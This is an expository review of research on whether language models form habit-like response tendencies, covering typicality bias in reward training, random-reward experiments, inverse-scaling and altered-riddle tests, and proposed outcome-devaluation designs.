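A program that checks answers pays the same for common and rare wording. People may not. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people who rate a model's outputs tend to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Their model of the reward is

reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the penalised-reward formula raises the old probability to the power 1 + α ÷ β. If α equals β, the power is 2, so odds of 10 to 1 between two equally good answers become 100 to 1. Reward training would then strengthen the old preference even if it worked perfectly.

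The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompts, where raters had judged both responses in each pair equally correct. The response with the higher probability under a pretrained model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. But even among equally correct responses, clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of this preference may not be bias. The estimates also depend on the scale of the ratings, so they don't determine how much sharpening to expect in any particular model.

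Sharpening isn't universal, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce outputs that are too varied. It also cites evidence that the largest loss of variety comes from imitation training in some model families and from preference training in others.

### Practice with random rewards

If repetition alone strengthens outputs, a model might improve at something by practising it, even if its rewards are unrelated to its performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of maths problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

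This is weaker evidence for value-free learning than it appears, because the training rule differs from the habit rule. When rewards are random, an output is as likely to have a negative advantage as an equally large positive one, so its average update is zero, whereas the habit rule would strengthen it every time. One proposed explanation for the gains is that clipping, which limits the size of each update, breaks this balance in favour of what the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason in computer code. Another is that the model had memorised the test. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third is that stronger models benefit from random rewards more generally. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. The gains largely disappeared on a newer set of problems, and Llama and OLMo models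 improved little or got worse.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison between two versions of an OLMo model, one of which had trained on 5 billion more tokens. Both then learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, so the cause must be what the models had already learned.

Informative rewards can weaken an old tendency. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), correct rewards made a Qwen model use code less often when solving logic puzzles, whereas random rewards had no significant effect. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compares rewards based on checking a model's answers with a "lottery" that gives rewards at random, at the model's original success rate. The model's attempts became valid more often with the checker but not with the lottery. Because the lottery gave the model practice without useful feedback, this result is a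 problem for any claim that repetition is all that matters once reward training begins.

### Varying repetition and reward separately

Habit theory predicts that reward adds nothing once repetition is matched. To test this properly, researchers would need to vary reward and repetition independently in one model, as Nebe and colleagues did with people. They could invent questions, randomly assign each answer 10 or 1,000 copies in the pretraining text, and then assign each answer a high or low reward in later training. The final test would give no rewards.

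Ordinary reward training would spoil the comparison, because a model soon produces highly rewarded answers more often and so is trained on them more. The researchers would have to use a fixed set of stored answers, as in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, with each answer appearing equally often. The last column of the table is based on an old probability proportional to each answer's number of copies, rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and a β of 0.2.

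| Copies and reward | Value-free habit | Cached value | Relative weight under the penalised-reward formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies, high reward | Strong | Strong | 2,000 |
| 1,000 copies, low reward | Strong | Weak | 100 |
| 10 copies, high reward | Weak | Strong | 20 |
| 10 copies, low reward | Weak | Weak | 1 |

A pure habit pattern is unlikely, since reward training is designed to change a model according to the rewards. Two more interesting questions are how large a reward it takes to cancel a hundredfold difference in copies, and whether the old preference returns on questions left out of the reward training.

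The search found no study with this design. Zhao and colleagues varied repetition but always rewarded correct answers, while Wei and colleagues randomly assigned the number of copies but gave no rewards. The closest study is *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which raises or lowers the probability of a target output before reward training and examines how the starting probability interacts with the reward. However, it changes that probability by fine-tuning the model on the target, not by varying how often the target appears in pretraining. Models forget recent training at different rates depending on how varied the examples were, so reward may change a probability produced by brief fine-tuning more easily than an equal one built up over all of pretraining.

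## Do frequent outputs persist when they no longer serve the task?

Models often give a familiar answer even when a change to the question has made it wrong. In one 2026 test, nine models answered 85% of well-known riddles correctly but only 51% of altered versions that no longer contained a trick. Habit may explain this, but a model may also be unable to work out the new answer, or may assume the odd wording is a mistake. These tests also differ from outcome devaluation, which makes the result of a response worthless.

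### Three causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose a user asks a model to add 35 and 47 in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" stands for nine. The correct answer is 83, but in ordinary arithmetic it would be 82. A model might answer 82 because it can't add in base nine. It might be able to add in base nine but produce the ordinary sum anyway. Or it might treat "base nine" as a mistake in the request. Only a model that can do the sum, takes the instruction literally and still writes 82 is showing something like a habit.

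An answer of 73 would suggest a slip in the calculation, whereas 82 fits all three causes. Other controls can separate them.

| Control | Cannot work it out | Can, but the usual answer comes out | Takes the instruction for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an equally hard task with no familiar rival answer | Still fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| State that the odd wording is deliberate | Still fails | Still gives the usual answer | Gives the new answer |
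| Test each step of the task separately | Fails some steps | Passes | Passes, if the steps look normal |

### Unfinished proverbs and misspelled words

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes, and in two of those the instruction conflicted with a frequent output.

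Memo Trap has 936 items. In one, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". The model is scored on whether it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so guessing would score 50%. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as size increased. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Resisting Correction tests, with 7,344 items, whether a model can repeat a sentence exactly, including an oddity such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually chose the odd word correctly, and larger models failed more often.

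The larger models that made copying errors were probably able to do the task, because smaller and generally weaker models could. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned stronger predictions about typical text, and that these predictions affect their output more than the prompt does. This agrees with habit theory if larger models have also had more practice. But by "larger" they mean trained with more computing power, which can be due to more text or more parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of model size.

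The models may also have treated "prios" as a typing mistake, and the decline was steeper in two families that developers had trained further using human ratings. A typing mistake is less plausible in Memo Trap, since hardly anyone would ask for a quote ending in "heavy" by accident. However, the researchers point out that a model favouring "fonder" could be starting a longer quote that ends in "heavy".

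These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that accuracy recovered in still larger models on six of the eleven tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy recovered or stopped falling on every task where it had declined. One example hardly changes how often a model has been trained on "fonder". It probably helped by making the request clearer or giving the instruction more weight. If the response had not depended on the prompt at all, the example would not have changed it.

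### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models could already do and changed a rule in each. They also gave the models a comprehension check, an easier question to test whether they understood the new rule. For base nine, the model had to give the next whole number after a given one. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4 when prompted to think step by step.

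| Task | Accuracy, usual rule | Accuracy, changed rule | Check on the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base ten, then base nine) | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Locating three objects from compass directions (normal, then turned by 180°) | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Working out what a program does (list positions numbered from 0, then from 1) | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Completing a set of three cards in the game SET (normal, then with one rule inverted) | 100% | 61% | 96% |

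The high scores on the check make it unlikely that GPT-4 overlooked the new rules. But it may still have been unable to add in base nine, because adding two numbers is harder than naming the number after 8. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose to 88%. The examples may have taught it the procedure or made it less likely to give the ordinary sum. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations, because 82 and 73 both count as wrong.

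GPT-4 also did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is, so similarity to ordinary arithmetic can't explain this result, but more practice with bases 8 and 16 can. Lack of practice is a kind of inability, so at least part of the failure in base 9 doesn't resemble a habit.

The drop in accuracy on the compass task is harder to explain by inability, because GPT-4 could always state where each direction now pointed and only had to apply this to locate an object. Counting a trial as correct only if all three objects were in the right place exaggerates the drop, but accuracy for single objects still fell from 99% to 36%.

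Drawing was the best-controlled task because each picture also showed whether GPT-4 had understood the instruction. The researchers asked it to write code that drew an object upside down or rotated, along with a line that would normally be at the top. In some pictures, the line was in its new position but the house or penguin was still upright, so GPT-4 had evidently understood the instruction. In others, such as those of a cake and a unicorn, it turned the object but drew it badly, which looks more like inability.

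Human judges' scores roughly indicate how much each cause contributed. For a quarter turn, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93% to 21% on objects with a normal way up, but only from 76% to 70% on objects without one, which the judges couldn't mark down for facing the wrong way. Worse drawing therefore seems to explain only a small part of the larger drop. However, the two groups contained different objects, and a house may be harder to draw sideways than a ball.

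These results are for models from 2023. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time, but could adapt given enough time to think and revise.

### Famous puzzles without the trick

More recent tests use well-known puzzles, because models have probably been trained on the original solutions many times. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses famous puzzles that people made trivial with small edits. In a puzzle about opening and closing locker doors, a Gemini model answered 10 both for the original and for an edited version that needed none of the original reasoning. The people who edited the puzzles were told to check that large models still got the new versions wrong, so the collection shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

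*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The strongest models were almost perfect on the originals and much less accurate on the variants. Most errors were either stock solutions that no longer fit the puzzle or needlessly elaborate reasoning. Prompts that encouraged structured thinking narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so nothing needs explaining. Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

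| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine models | 85% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| People | 51% | 81% |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as a trick question. The researchers tested whether memory was responsible by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. Each one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer to the altered version by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance of being right to about 43%.

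A habit would produce this pattern, since a better-learned response interferes more. General inability explains it poorly, because remembering a riddle better shouldn't make it harder to work out that Monday follows Sunday. But memory doesn't make failure inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet their scores on altered riddles were 51 points apart.

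The models may have treated the alterations as mistakes. "How is this possible?" is an odd question about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, and a model might reasonably treat it as a misremembered riddle. This explanation also fits the memory result, because a model that can recite a riddle can also recognise a misquoted version. Stating in the prompt that the wording is deliberate would help to distinguish this explanation from the persistence of a frequent answer.

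The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the human scores don't measure how well someone with a well-practised answer would handle the altered version. All nine models also answered without extended reasoning, so their scores can't tell us how these or newer models perform when they reason first.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has reinterpreted the question. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, in which a breeding pair of rabbits multiplies according to the Fibonacci sequence. It made the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without reasoning training answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and used the Fibonacci sequence anyway.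 Longer reasoning generally raises accuracy, but it can also lead a model to reason its way out of following an unusual instruction.

Models don't always show a detectable preference for familiar solutions. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) took published puzzles with one solution each and removed clues until each had several valid solutions, including the original. Models that had learned the original by repetition should have favoured it, but three open models gave it about as often as simple search procedures predicted. The differences were at most 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points either way. However, nobody knows whether these puzzles were in the models' training text, and if they weren't, the models had no learned response to favour.

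### Why a changed instruction is not devaluation

In the rat experiments, devaluation made the rat want the food less but didn't change how to get it. An instruction to end a quote with "heavy" changes which word is correct, so it tests whether a model can replace one response with another. That may require a new calculation, whereas a rat that now finds the food disgusting only has to stop pressing the lever.

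Changed instructions resemble the situations that produce action slips more than they resemble tests in which an outcome loses its value. A driver who heads for their old address after moving still wants to get to the new one. Slips are evidence about habits, but they don't show that a response is insensitive to the value of its outcome.

It isn't obvious what would count as an outcome for a language model. During pretraining, a model receives nothing for predicting "fonder", so there is nothing to devalue. In reward training, the score determines how the procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers), but the model doesn't usually get the score as input or obtain it the way a rat obtains food. Switching the reward off isn't devaluation either, because a model with fixed weights will behave as before whether or not its behaviour is habitual. To devalue an outcome, researchers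 first have to create one that the model can represent and compare with others.

### A devaluation test for a language model

An invented game could provide such outcomes. Whenever a bell rings, the player writes either "dax" or "wug". Writing "dax" earns a red coin and writing "wug" earns a blue coin, each worth one point. The test would have four steps.

1. Train a model on 1,000 stored rounds, 900 with dax and 100 with wug, giving every round the same reward. Train a second copy with the numbers swapped, in case the model happens to prefer one of the words.
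2. Announce that red coins are now worthless, without mentioning dax or wug. For other copies, make the blue coins worthless instead.
3. Ask which coin dax brings and how much each coin is worth.
4. Ring the bell again, ask the model to earn as many points as it can, and record its choices without showing any coins or points.

Storing the rounds in advance fixes how often the model practises each word. The reward is the same every time, so the two words differ only in repetition. The table shows what each theory predicts for the copy that practised dax 900 times.

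| What controls the choice | Red coins worthless | Blue coins worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Nearly always wug | Nearly always dax |
| Cached values | Dax and wug about equally | Dax and wug about equally |
| Value-free habit | Dax about 90% of the time | Dax about 90% of the time |

Choices based on cached values should be split equally between the two words, because both have always earned one point. A value-free habit would instead favor dax, which has been chosen more often. This test therefore separates value-free habits from cached values, unlike the ordinary devaluation test.

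The model's choices are more likely to reflect a mixture of habit and goals than either alone. Suppose practice favours dax by 9 to 1, and the announcement that red coins are worthless multiplies the odds against dax by 20. The model would still write dax 31% of the time. The copy that practised dax only 100 times would write it about 0.6% of the time after the same announcement. Comparing the two copies could therefore reveal an effect of repetition even if both usually avoided dax.

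The questions about coins are essential because a model that has lost the information that dax brings red coins may keep writing dax for that reason. Asking an animal or a person such questions before the test might change the result, but researchers can question a language model in one conversation and test it in another, using identical weights.

Fixed weights also avoid a problem that arises when testing rats. A rat that presses without getting food gradually learns that pressing no longer works, so the test has to be short. A model with fixed weights can't learn this way, so researchers could test it thousands of times. But it can still learn from its prompt. If the model writes dax three times in the same conversation, those answers become part of the text it is continuing and may make a fourth more likely. It could also learn to switch from a displayed score. Each choice should therefore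 take place in a new conversation that contains only the rules, the announcement and the bell.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a related experiment but haven't run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then devalue the outcome, either by telling the agent it has lost its value or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. They want to compare weak goal-directed control and excessive habit as explanations of compulsive behaviour in people.

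If habits are too strong, the agent should ignore devaluation only after long training, while still knowing which response brings which outcome. If goal-directed control is weak, the agent should ignore devaluation even after brief training and have poor knowledge of the outcomes. Silencing the connection from cue to response should restore sensitivity to devaluation only if habits are too strong. This last test requires finding separate habit and goal-directed components inside the agent, which may not be possible in a language model.

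This design can't show whether repetition or reward made the response persist, because it varies the length of training and the agent that practises more also earns more reward. Schulz and Scheuber mention the theory that habits come from repeating recent actions, but leave it out because it makes the same predictions as excessive habit in their experiment. Varying repetition while keeping the reward the same, as in the coin game, would separate the effects of repetition and reward.

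They also identify a problem that doesn't arise with rats. Training text contains descriptions of habits, and a model might keep responding because that is what usually happens in those descriptions. As a control, they give an untrained copy of the model a description of the training history. If the copy persists just as much, the trained model's persistence doesn't show that practice created a habit. The comparison is informative only if the copy can use such a description in some other task.

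### Do models use the abilities they have?

Research on goal-directedness offers a way to deal with inability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with the best it could do using the abilities it has shown elsewhere:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

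In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contained random errors. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model's measuring skills would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because 16.5 is three quarters of the way from 15 to 17. The researchers estimated the height the model's skills would allow by testing how accurately it measured single blocks when that was its only task.

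Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models were from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's responses.

The same method could improve the tests with changed rules. If a model gets each of the two steps in a base-nine sum right 95% of the time, it should get about 90% of whole sums right. A score of 40% would then mean that something other than inability at the separate steps was causing errors. But low goal-directedness isn't the same as habit, since a model that measures too little may have no competing response. Everitt and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in another of their measures, the number of times a model measures a single block. A high count may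 reflect persistence, or the model may be stuck repeating its last output.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing devaluation. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of its moves that didn't lead efficiently to the goal, 75% went towards the key. This figure is less striking than it sounds, because about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to a key that isn't in its own row or column.

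In another grid, the model could choose between two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67% of runs. Since doing so didn't lengthen its path, this shows only a preference for keys, not a failure to pursue the goal.

A model fetching a key that no longer opens anything is like a rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But Arghal and colleagues didn't train the model to fetch keys, so nobody knows how much practice it had at fetching them. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were for, which may have suggested that the key mattered. Researchers could test whether the behavior is a habit by training copies of the model on different numbers of grids where the key is needed, then testing all of them on grids without a door.
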